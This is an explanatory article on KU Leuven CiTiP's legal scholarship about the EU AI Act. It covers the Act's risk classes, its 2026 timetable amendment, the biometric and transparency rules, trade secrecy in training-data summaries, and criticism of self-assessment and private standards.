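# KU Leuven CiTiP's legal analysis of the EU AI Act

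## The research centre, the AI Act and its timetable

The Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP) is a research unit of the Faculty of Law and Criminology at KU Leuven, a university in Belgium. Its staff study data protection, media, cybersecurity and intellectual property law, and have also studied the regulation of artificial intelligence since the European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act in 2021. The Act bans a small number of uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on a longer list and leaves most AI alone. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The EU amended it in July 2026, before its most demanding rules had taken effect.

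### The centre and its people

Over 85 researchers work at the centre, according to imec's page *CiTiP*. Imec, the Leuven institute for nanoelectronics and digital technology, counts CiTiP among its research groups. The two are linked through iMinds, a Flemish digital research centre that CiTiP helped to found and that later merged with imec, according to the CiTiP researcher Alessandro Bruni. Within the university, CiTiP also belongs to Leuven.AI, a network for AI research. It has worked on law and technology for more than thirty years, according to KU Leuven's job notice *RU CiTiP* (2024).

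Peggy Valcke, professor of law and technology, co-directs CiTiP. According to IViR's *Prof. P. Valcke*, she has also sat on the executive board of the Belgian telecoms regulator since January 2024. Jan De Bruyne, professor of IT law and head of the centre according to SMU's *Jan De Bruyne*, studies who is liable when an AI system causes damage. Els Kindt wrote her doctorate on data protection and biometric technologies and, according to IViR's *C.A. Jasserand*, founded the centre's Biometric Law Lab. Katerina Yordanova, a doctoral researcher supervised by Valcke in 2023, has commented on the Act as a whole since the first draft.

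Several of their colleagues taught at a training day in Bruges on 10 February 2025. Its programme, KU Leuven's *Navigating the EU AI Act*, shows how they divide the field. Thomas Gils and Wannes Ooms taught the basics, including the Act's scope, categories of system and deadlines. Gils researches the Act's transparency rules, while Ooms, a former in-house lawyer in the semiconductor industry, covers AI and data law more generally. Koen Vranckaert, who studies the safety and cybersecurity of digital technologies, explained technical standards. Andrea Palumbo covered fundamental rights.

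CiTiP researchers publish on the centre's blog, in working papers and in academic journals, and do much of the underlying research in EU-funded projects. The researchportal.be page *Peggy Valcke* lists 91 projects for Valcke alone, including one on regulatory sandboxes for AI (supervised schemes in which firms develop or test a system with a regulator's guidance). Where a claim was published matters when judging it, because a blog post can appear within days of a new draft, whereas a journal article is peer reviewed but may appear after the draft it discusses has changed. The centre takes no official position on the Act, so each argument is its authors' own.

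Organisations that have to comply are more likely to come across CiTiP's work through the Knowledge Centre Data and Society. The Flemish government created and funds the centre, which draws on three research groups: CiTiP, imec-SMIT at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and imec-MICT at Ghent University (OECD, *Knowledge Centre for Data and Society*, 2025). Gils and Ooms work there, explaining the law to Belgian and Flemish policymakers, companies, public bodies and citizens. The centre's practical publications include a timeline of the Act's new deadlines, issued on 26 August 2026 (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, *brAInfood*), and a guide to the duty to build up staff knowledge of AI, issued on 29 August 2026 (Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*).

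### How the Act sorts AI

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, which depends mostly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk.

Article 5 bans the practices in the Act's highest risk tier. The Commission lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and, with exceptions, real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places.

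High-risk systems may enter the market only under certain conditions. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must check under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. Medical devices and lifts are typical examples. Under Article 6(2), it is high-risk if Annex III lists its intended use. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A filter provision, Article 6(3), exempts some systems in these areas from the high-risk class.

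Below the high-risk class, Article 50 imposes transparency duties. People must know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and deep fakes must be labelled. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems, and Ivanova (2023), in slides on the Commission's proposal, described the two classes as "not mutually exclusive". All other systems, such as spam filters and most video games, face hardly any obligations under the Act beyond a general duty to support staff in learning about AI.

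General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no single intended use, so a scheme that sorts by intended use suits them poorly. The Act therefore regulates them in a separate chapter. Developers must document their models, share information with companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk".

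Obligations under the Act also depend on a party's role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes.

If a software firm sells a supermarket chain a program for ranking job applications, the program is high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment. The firm is the provider and has most of the obligations. It must manage risks, govern the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, make logging and human oversight possible, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The JRC, the Commission's research service, treats these requirements as the core of the high-risk regime. The firm must then carry out a conformity assessment, which it does itself for a recruitment tool, and register the program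 in an EU database. It must also give its customer instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these must include the program's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the firm measured it, foreseeable circumstances that could endanger fundamental rights and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people.

The supermarket chain is the deployer, so Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, use relevant input data where it controls the input, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system plays a part in decisions about them. A public hospital that bought the same program would also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, because Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private bodies providing public services.

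The roles can change. If the chain put its own brand on the program or substantially modified it, the chain would become a provider under Article 25. If the program ran on another company's language model, that company would have to give the software firm documentation about the model. If the firm added a feature that inferred applicants' emotions from their faces in a video interview, the program would move from the high-risk class to the banned one, because the Commission's guidelines on Article 5 extend the workplace ban on inferring emotions to recruitment.

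### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliament briefing on the proposal, described it as the first attempt anywhere to regulate AI horizontally, meaning across sectors.

CiTiP's early reactions included an article published nine weeks later, on 25 June, in a newsletter of the International Bar Association. In *The EU's draft regulation on artificial intelligence (part 1)*, Yordanova (2021) found the draft's definition of AI "certainly an improvement" on the one the Commission's expert group had used in its ethics guidelines. She also accepted that some of the exceptions to the ban on biometric identification had valid aims. Most of the article was critical, mainly of the drafting. Yordanova argued that the definition of provider was so wide that it covered both Microsoft and a lone developer of free software,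 and that it was unclear whether uploading code to GitHub, a public repository, counted as placing it on the market. The draft defined emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", although intention is a term of criminal law that national systems handle differently. The ban on subliminal techniques depended on "materially distorting" behaviour, a phrase that resembled a test in consumer law but that the draft did not define. Yordanova also saw little reason for companies to join a regulatory sandbox that offered them no leeway.

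The legislators met some of these objections. The adopted Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 now ties material distortion to an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision, and a firm that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith while in a sandbox is exempt from administrative fines under the Act. The Act also replaced the draft's annex of AI techniques, which Yordanova had called confusing, with a general description of a machine-based system that infers how to generate outputs. But the word "intentions" remains in Article 3(39), and the police ban on real-time biometric identification still forbids the use of these systems but not their sale, an asymmetry Yordanova had noticed.

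The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council's decision, and general-purpose models became one of the hardest points in the negotiations among the Parliament, the Council and the Commission in the second half of 2023. The three institutions reached a political agreement on the night of 8 December. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

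This sequence matters when reading CiTiP's older work because the 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models and no fundamental rights impact assessment. The draft also called deployers "users", and many of its article numbers differ from those of the final Act.

### The 2026 amendment

Under the original timetable, the main high-risk duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. By late 2025 the European standards bodies were behind schedule with the harmonised standards that providers would rely on to prove compliance, and member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise providers. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a wider package to simplify digital law. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final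 green light to simplification of EU rules* reported. The Council approved it on 29 June.

The resulting European Union *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has been in force since 27 July 2026. It confirms that the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for those under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The delay covers the rules on classification, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers, including the fundamental rights impact assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the general date of application has not changed.

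| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the AI literacy duty and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; most rules on authorities and penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
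| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a working regulatory sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III systems, such as recruitment tools |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row relates to an exemption in the Act that the amendment made more generous. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, one lawfully sold unit extends the exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. If the software firm first sells its ranking program in 2027, before the December deadline, it can keep selling the identical program to private employers in 2029 without a conformity assessment.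 The effects of the postponement may therefore last longer than sixteen months.

The new ban covers providers who build systems to generate the forbidden material, and those whose systems foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lack reasonable safeguards. The AI literacy duty was relaxed, so providers and deployers must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level of literacy. A narrower definition of "safety component" keeps functions that only add convenience or efficiency out of the high-risk class. Machinery is now regulated almost entirely under its own sectoral law. The Commission's AI Office gained exclusive supervision, with exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model.

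### Three kinds of work

CiTiP's publications on the Act use different methods, which support different conclusions. Some are close readings of the text, including an article-by-article commentary that Valcke co-edited. In a close reading, a lawyer works out which cases a term such as "remote biometric identification" covers. This can expose an ambiguity or a conflict between two provisions and make one interpretation more persuasive than another, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding ruling on which is correct.

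Other authors at the centre criticise the law's design, asking whether the rules would protect people even if everyone obeyed them. They can identify missing checks or bad incentives, but cannot yet measure how often providers exploit them, because the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The centre has also helped to make the AFRIA template, which police forces can use to assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights. Such a template can break a broad legal duty into questions an officer is able to answer. Only records of its use could show whether the answers change what a force buys or does.

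## Close readings of the rules on biometrics, transparency and general-purpose models

Lawyers call the close reading of a statute "doctrinal analysis". They start with the wording of a provision, then consider its context, its purpose and its fit with other legislation. The context includes the Act's definitions and its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but are not binding. The Court of Justice interprets EU law in much the same way, so a good doctrinal argument also indicates what the Court might decide.

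These steps can lead to different conclusions, as with the ban on emotion recognition at work. Article 5(1)(f) forbids AI systems that infer a person's emotions in the workplace, without specifying the data they use. On the wording alone, an employer could not use software to detect frustration in employees' emails. But Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and recital 44 expresses concern about such systems. The European Commission followed this context in its *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* of February 2025, under which the ban covers inferring emotions from how a person types but not from what they write. The ban's purpose gives this reading less support, because recital 44 also mentions the imbalance of power at work, which is the same whether the employer analyses faces or emails.

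### The Kluwer commentary

Pehlivan, Forgó and Valcke (2024) applied this method to the whole law, article by article, in the 1,512-page *The EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*. Of the three editors, Peggy Valcke is the CiTiP member, and Nikolaus Forgó works at the University of Vienna. The book has more than eighty contributors, including academics, practising lawyers, judges and regulators.

Two chapters cover CiTiP's specialities. Els Kindt and Catherine Jasserand wrote nearly ninety pages on the prohibited practices in Article 5, and Thomas Gils wrote on the transparency duties in Article 50. Authors from outside the centre wrote the chapters on the Act's scope and definitions, and the Cambridge law faculty lists another outside contribution, *Economic Regulation and the AI Act* (2024). The book is therefore a collection of signed opinions, and each chapter gives its own authors' views.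 It covers the text of July 2024, so it predates the Commission's guidelines and the 2026 amendment.

### Four bans on biometric systems

Kindt (2025) later summarised the biometric rules for engineers in *EU biometric data regulation*, an IEEE Biometrics Council newsletter article signed with a Leiden University affiliation, not a CiTiP one. Kindt counted four bans that explicitly involve biometric data. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out that only the ban on real-time identification by the police was in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The legislators added the other three during the negotiations.

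| Provision | Banned practice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(e) | Untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV to create or expand facial recognition databases | None |
| Article 5(1)(f) | Inferring emotions in workplaces and educational institutions | Medical or safety reasons |
| Article 5(1)(g) | Sorting individuals by their biometric data in order to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophical beliefs, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
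| Article 5(1)(h) | Real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement | Targeted searches for certain victims and missing people; specific threats to life or of terrorism; finding suspects of listed serious crimes |

The scraping ban responds to companies such as Clearview AI, a US firm that licensed its face recognition technology to police forces in the EU. Data protection authorities in the Netherlands, France, Greece and Italy have fined the company. Kindt reads the ban as covering public and private bodies, including the police. The ban has no exceptions, but its wording limits its scope. The Commission's guidelines exclude the scraping of voice recordings and databases of faces that developers use only to train or test a model without identifying anyone.

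The ban on biometric categorisation is narrower than the problem Kindt describes. She warns that biometric data can reveal a person's race, health or age, and cites a 2018 study in which Buolamwini and Gebru found that gender recognition worked considerably less well for darker-skinned women than for white men. Of race, health and age, only race is on the list in Article 5(1)(g). Software that infers a person's health from the face therefore falls outside the ban, although Annex III would normally make it high-risk. In *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives a typical example of a forbidden system, in which a social media platform infers users' sexual orientation from their photos to target advertisements.

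The definition of biometric categorisation also excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Kindt gives the example of an online marketplace whose filter detects facial features so that a shopper can preview a product. The exclusion covers the filter only if the shopper cannot use it separately from the main service.

Police may use real-time identification under the exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that permits it. The law must keep within the three aims in the Act and require a judge or an independent administrative authority to approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

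Kindt expects disputes over the boundary between "real-time" identification and later identification from recordings, which is high-risk but lawful in principle. As a rule of thumb, the Commission's guidelines treat a delay as significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Police who searched their footage an hour after a demonstration would therefore probably be outside the ban, although this might deter people from demonstrating about as much as real-time identification would.

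Kindt also notes that Article 5 does not ban real-time remote identification in public places by private companies, or by public bodies acting for reasons other than law enforcement. Such systems would usually be high-risk, and data protection law would still apply. A system that only verifies a claimed identity, such as a fingerprint reader on an office door, is not high-risk.

### Two definitions of biometric data

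All of these rules depend on the meaning of "biometric data", which EU law defines in more than one way. *AI Act's ripple effect on biometric data* (Sumer, Menéndez González and colleagues, 2024) compares the definitions in the AI Act with those in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and in several specialised laws. Four of the six authors, including Kindt, worked at CiTiP's Biometric Law Lab. The other two were at the European University Institute and the University of Groningen.

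The GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing, relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition is the same except that it omits the unique identification requirement.

The Commission's proposal copied the GDPR's definition of biometric data. In 2022 the Council removed the requirement of unique identification. In 2023 the Parliament instead kept the GDPR's definition and added a second category, "biometrics-based data", for signals such as facial expressions, pulse or gait that might or might not identify someone. The final text uses the Council's wording.

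The legislators wanted to regulate software that can classify a face as angry without being able to tell whose face it is. Because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, keeping the GDPR's fourth element would have let a developer argue that a system unable to identify anyone fell outside the rules. Sumer and colleagues therefore call the new definition logical and more protective of fundamental rights.

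The CiTiP researchers still doubt that the AI Act's definition of biometric data makes the law clearer. Article 3(34) leaves out an element of the GDPR's definition, but under Recital 14 the term should be interpreted in the light of that definition. A court that gave the recital much weight would bring the missing element back. This seems unlikely, because recitals are not binding and the legislators deleted the element deliberately.

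Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person. Scholars have disagreed on whether this covers verification, where a system compares one face with one stored record, or only identification, where it searches a whole database. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, decided in 2023 that it covers both. Other laws use different definitions or terms. The rules on police cooperation through the Schengen Information System, a shared database for police and border guards, treat photographs and DNA profiles as biometric data but leave out behavioural characteristics. The payment services directive avoids the term and refers to "inherence", meaning something the user is.

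Sumer and colleagues conclude that the EU should pass a dedicated law with one harmonised definition. Their comparison shows that the current definitions differ, but it is less clear that a single one would be better. They concede that a border database and a payment app may need different definitions. The two main definitions also do not impose contradictory duties, since an organisation can comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act. The practical danger is that it will apply the wrong definition and overlook a duty under one of the laws.

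### One camera system in a shop and in an office

Suppose a retail chain installs cameras with software that estimates from people's faces whether they are pleased, bored or angry, without identifying anyone.

If the cameras film customers in a shop, the measurements of their faces are biometric data under the AI Act, and the software is an emotion recognition system. The ban does not apply, because customers are neither at work nor in education. Annex III makes the system high-risk, and Article 50 requires the chain to tell customers about it. However, the chain does not use the measurements to identify anyone, so the strict rules of Article 9 of the GDPR may not apply. The chain could then try to rely on an ordinary legal basis, such as its legitimate interests. A compliance officer who knew only the GDPR might conclude that the chain processes no biometric data and miss its duties under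 the AI Act. If the chain later added a function to recognise returning customers, Article 9 would apply as well.

If the chain films staff in its head office, the system is illegal unless it is used for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both the vendor that sells the software for this purpose and the chain that uses it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Under its guidelines, an employer cannot justify general monitoring of stress or burnout as a safety measure.

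Whether the system is legal depends on whose emotions it reads. A shop is also a workplace, so the guidelines treat a supermarket that tracks its employees' happiness as breaking the law. They allow cameras that look for suspicious behaviour among customers, provided that the shop makes sure it does not track staff, which may be hard with a camera above a till.

The Commission accepts emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect the person's job. Article 5(1)(f) contains no such exception, so an employer who relied on the Commission's view could be found in breach if the Court read the ban more strictly.

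### Transparency under Article 50

The duty to tell shoppers about the cameras comes from Article 50, which Gils analysed for the Kluwer commentary. In *A Detailed Analysis of Article 50 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, Gils (2024) distinguished five situations: interactive systems such as chatbots; synthetic content; emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; deep fakes; and synthetic text informing the public on matters of public interest. In the first two, providers must build disclosure into the product, while in the other three, deployers must inform people when they use it.

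Gils's analysis dates from June 2024. The European Commission later interpreted the same provisions in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, which it approved on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, as McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* notes. They settle some of the article's ambiguities and leave others for companies and courts to resolve.

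A provider need not disclose that a system, such as a chatbot, is AI if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. Barata Mir (2025), in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper on the website of a technology industry association, considered this exception broad and in need of elaboration, and noted that what is obvious changes as people get used to AI. Barata Mir also found the phrase "intended to interact directly with natural persons" undefined, and proposed limiting it to systems that answer a user's input, which would cover chatbots but not email autoresponders. The paper also suggested that a provider could disclose the use of AI in its terms of service. This is harder to defend, because Article 50(5) requires clear and distinguishable information by the first interaction.

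The European Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. It has also addressed AI agents, which carry out tasks and may contact people other than their user. According to Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a provider must design an agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable, and also to the person directing it when it asks for authorisation or reports on progress. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table should therefore disclose that it is AI. But the general test remains abstract. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons warned that an earlier version of the guidance relied on the "average consumer" of consumer law, which would be of limited use to small firms without lawyers.

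The duty to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form applies only "as far as this is technically feasible", and does not cover tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) examines how blurred the line is between legitimate editing and manipulation. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, argues that provenance tracking fails when editors and a language model revise a text repeatedly. It also argues that the exemption for assistive tools does not help, because a fact-checking system does more than assist with editing.

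The Commission's guidelines cover this duty in much more detail than the Act does. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* explains that the exemption for computer code does not cover the plain-language documentation that comes with it. Strictly technical outputs are exempt while they stay within a defined professional group, but lose the exemption if someone puts them into a marketing presentation. These examples help a provider classify a file but do not establish when a watermark is robust enough, and Reed Smith's *Always read the label* objects that the guidelines leave the most important practical questions unanswered.

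Article 3(60) defines deep fakes as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. Read literally, this might exclude a realistic portrait of someone who does not exist. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the Commission's draft guidelines included such portraits but left out clearly unrealistic scenes, such as elephants driving cars. The purpose of preventing deception supports the Commission's reading, but the word "existing" gives a deployer a reasonable argument against it.

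Under the draft, a chatbot's provider may consider the average member of its target group, but someone who publishes a deep fake must consider everyone likely to see it.

The Act requires deployers in general to label deep fakes, but exempts uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Kindt's summary for engineers reverses this by linking the duty to use by law enforcement. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out that this exemption could cover a large share of social media users, so labelling by the platforms remains essential. Guidelines could not close this gap, because the exemption is in the Act itself.

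The last of Gils's situations, text on matters of public interest, has a wide exception. A deployer need not label the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A news site with a responsible editor can therefore publish reviewed AI-written articles without a label. *AI-generated journalism* (2024), which combined legal analysis with a representative survey of the Dutch population, concluded that Article 50 left many uncertainties and risked doing too little to protect readers from manipulation.

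### General-purpose models

Article 50 concerns what people can tell about an AI system when they encounter it. Under Article 53, outsiders can learn about the underlying model from its documentation, its copyright policy and a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The provider of a free and open-source model need not prepare documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, unless it poses systemic risk.

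The Act treats a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes it has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while one with 120 billion would need about 1.08 × 10^25 and exceed it.

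A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not pose systemic risks despite the amount of computation used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria in Annex XIII. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate and adversarially test those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

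*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026), by CiTiP professor Thomas Margoni and doctoral researcher Leona King, divides the disclosures required by Article 53 into three tiers according to who receives them. The AI Office and national authorities can demand the technical documentation in confidence. Companies that integrate the model receive what they need to comply with the Act. The public receives only the summary of training content. The copyright policy fits less neatly, because Article 53 does not expressly require providers to give it to anyone. Margoni and King infer a duty to give it to the AI Office from the provider's general duty to cooperate.

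Margoni and King mainly ask whether a provider can withhold information from the public summary by calling it a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Margoni and King doubt that most training data qualify, because collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, consist largely of publicly available material. The method a developer uses to select and filter the data may qualify, but the summary does not have to include it. They accept that some specialised datasets, such as annotated medical images, can be trade secrets.

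They read Article 78, which protects confidential information, as restricting what authorities may pass on, not as releasing a provider from a duty to publish. In their view, a provider that claims secrecy should have to prove it to an independent authority, whose reasoned decision a court could review. Even if the claim succeeded, the provider would have to publish understandable general information, such as the categories and sources of its data.

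This "authority-mediated" approach draws on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice. A credit-scoring company had cited trade secrets when it refused to give a person full access to information under the GDPR. The Court held that the company could not decide the matter alone and had to submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which would weigh the interests involved. Margoni and King find similar reasoning in *Antea Polska*, a public procurement case in which the Court required contracting authorities to check bidders' claims of confidentiality.

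They argue that the template the Commission issued in July 2025 for the public summary falls short of this standard because it leaves too much to providers. It relies on narrative description and limits how precisely anyone can identify a dataset. For content scraped from the web, for example, it asks most providers to list only the top 10% of domain names by volume of content. The publisher of a small specialist website might read the summary and still not know whether the provider had used its articles. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) reached a similar conclusion within days of the template's release, although Open Future had campaigned for a more demanding version and so had a stake in the outcome.

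Margoni and King propose that providers publish identifiers for major public and scraped sources and deposit sensitive details with the authorities, who could let vetted parties inspect them in a secure environment. A public register of anonymised decisions on secrecy claims would discourage providers from making exaggerated claims.

Their reading of Article 78 is persuasive, because the article protects information that authorities and others obtain while applying the Act. The analogy with *Dun & Bradstreet* is weaker. That case concerned an individual's enforceable right to information about a decision affecting them, whereas Article 53 gives a copyright holder no right to ask a provider for more than the summary. Recital 107 also describes the summary as "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed. So even a provider that accepts that it must justify any claim to secrecy,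 and that fills in the Commission's template completely, could leave the small publisher without an answer.

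## Criticism of risk classification, self-assessment and enforcement

Nathalie Smuha of KU Leuven has argued since 2021 that the AI Act's rules are badly designed, and that a provider can therefore follow all of them and still leave people unprotected. She made this argument in a 2021 work and a 2025 chapter, both written with Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham. Five other Birmingham researchers co-signed the 2021 work. Smuha did not write either one as a member of CiTiP. Her affiliation in 2021 was the law faculty's Department of International and European Law, and the 2025 chapter names only the university. CiTiP's Katerina Yordanova has paid more attention to regulatory sandboxes and technical standards, which might make the Act's design work.

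### Demands on the 2021 proposal

Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, welcomed the Commission's decision to propose binding rules but concluded that the draft did too little for fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy.

CiTiP objected to the draft AI Act's method of assessing interference with rights. Under human rights law, an interference must be necessary and proportionate to a narrowly defined aim. The draft instead let AI providers judge whether the "residual risk" left after their safeguards was acceptable. A company testing software that flags benefit fraud, for example, might accept a small share of false alarms. A court would also ask whether the authority needed the software at all and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

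Smuha and colleagues objected on rule-of-law grounds that the draft relied on providers to check their own compliance, gave affected people no way to complain or seek redress, and did not ensure that national authorities would have enough staff and money. On democracy, they wanted the public to have a say in revising the list of high-risk systems, deciding which residual risks were acceptable, and writing the technical standards.

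The legislators met some of these demands over the next three years.

| Demand in 2021 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Class emotion recognition and biometric categorisation as high-risk at the least | Met: Annex III lists both, and Article 5 bans some uses |
| Ban live biometric categorisation by the police | Mostly not met: the ban on inferring sensitive traits has an exception for law enforcement |
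| Make the list of eight high-risk areas amendable | Partly met: the Commission can add uses within an area, but only the legislators can add an area |
| Create a complaints mechanism | Met in form: Article 85 allows complaints to the supervising authority |
| Give individuals substantive rights | Partly met: Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions |
| Require more independent checks before a system reaches the market | Not met for most Annex III systems |
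| Let the public take part in revising the list and setting standards | Mostly not met: a forum of stakeholders advises the Commission |

The complaints mechanism is weaker than it looks because the legislators deleted a duty on authorities to respond to complaints, as Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) noted. The right to an explanation applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, so a person loses it if the provider has classified the system as not high-risk.

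### From fixed lists to private standards

After the AI Act was adopted, Smuha and Yeung (2025) argued in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act's main safeguards depend on decisions by the companies it regulates and by private standards bodies.

One criticism is that the Act relies on fixed lists. Annex III is exhaustive, so a harmful use that nobody foresaw stays outside the high-risk rules until the Commission adds it, while some harmless uses are covered. Member states cannot in principle close the gaps with national laws, because the Act harmonises the law across the single market. Smuha and Yeung argue that the filter provision also undermines the legal certainty for which lists are usually defended. A provider should be able to look up whether its product is on the list, but the provision lets it decide that a listed system is not high-risk.

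Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Smuha and Yeung object that the people exposed to these risks might judge them very differently. They also find Article 9(3) ambiguous. It limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so a provider might conclude that it can ignore any risk it cannot reduce. The Act's purpose supports the opposite reading, under which a system cannot lawfully go on sale if it has an unacceptable risk that the provider cannot reduce.

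The provider then carries out the conformity assessment. For seven of the eight Annex III areas, Article 43(2) prescribes an internal check without an outside certifier (a "notified body"). In the eighth, biometrics, a provider needs a notified body only if it has not fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute for them. Smuha and Yeung describe hiring a notified body as one of the options open to Annex III providers, which makes the Act sound more demanding than it is.

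Scholars of regulation call this approach "meta-regulation", in which the law requires a firm to control itself and the authorities supervise the firm's controls. It rests on the reasonable idea that a firm knows its own systems best. In response, Smuha and Yeung cite a study by Larson and Jordan, who found that over two years toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify most toys themselves, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. This is only indirect evidence about software, and recall figures also depend on how actively authorities look for unsafe toys.

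Their other example is the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone. About 40,000 women in France received these implants. A German notified body had certified the company, but it only had to audit PIP's quality management system and did not have to inspect the implants. The case therefore suggests that someone has to examine the product as well as the paperwork, and it is poor evidence for outside certification as such.

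The Act's requirements are broad, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with them. Following the standards is voluntary, but Smuha and Yeung expect most providers to do so, which would leave the standards bodies to decide in practice how much protection people get. Large companies dominate their committees, while few civil society groups can afford to take part. Most of the experts are engineers and computer scientists with little training in human rights law.

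Smuha and Yeung also doubt that any committee could turn fundamental rights into measurable requirements. Suppose a recruitment tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants. A standard can prescribe how to calculate the ratio between the two rates, here 0.8, and set a minimum. But whether the difference is unlawful discrimination depends on whether the employer has a legitimate aim and uses an appropriate and necessary method. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

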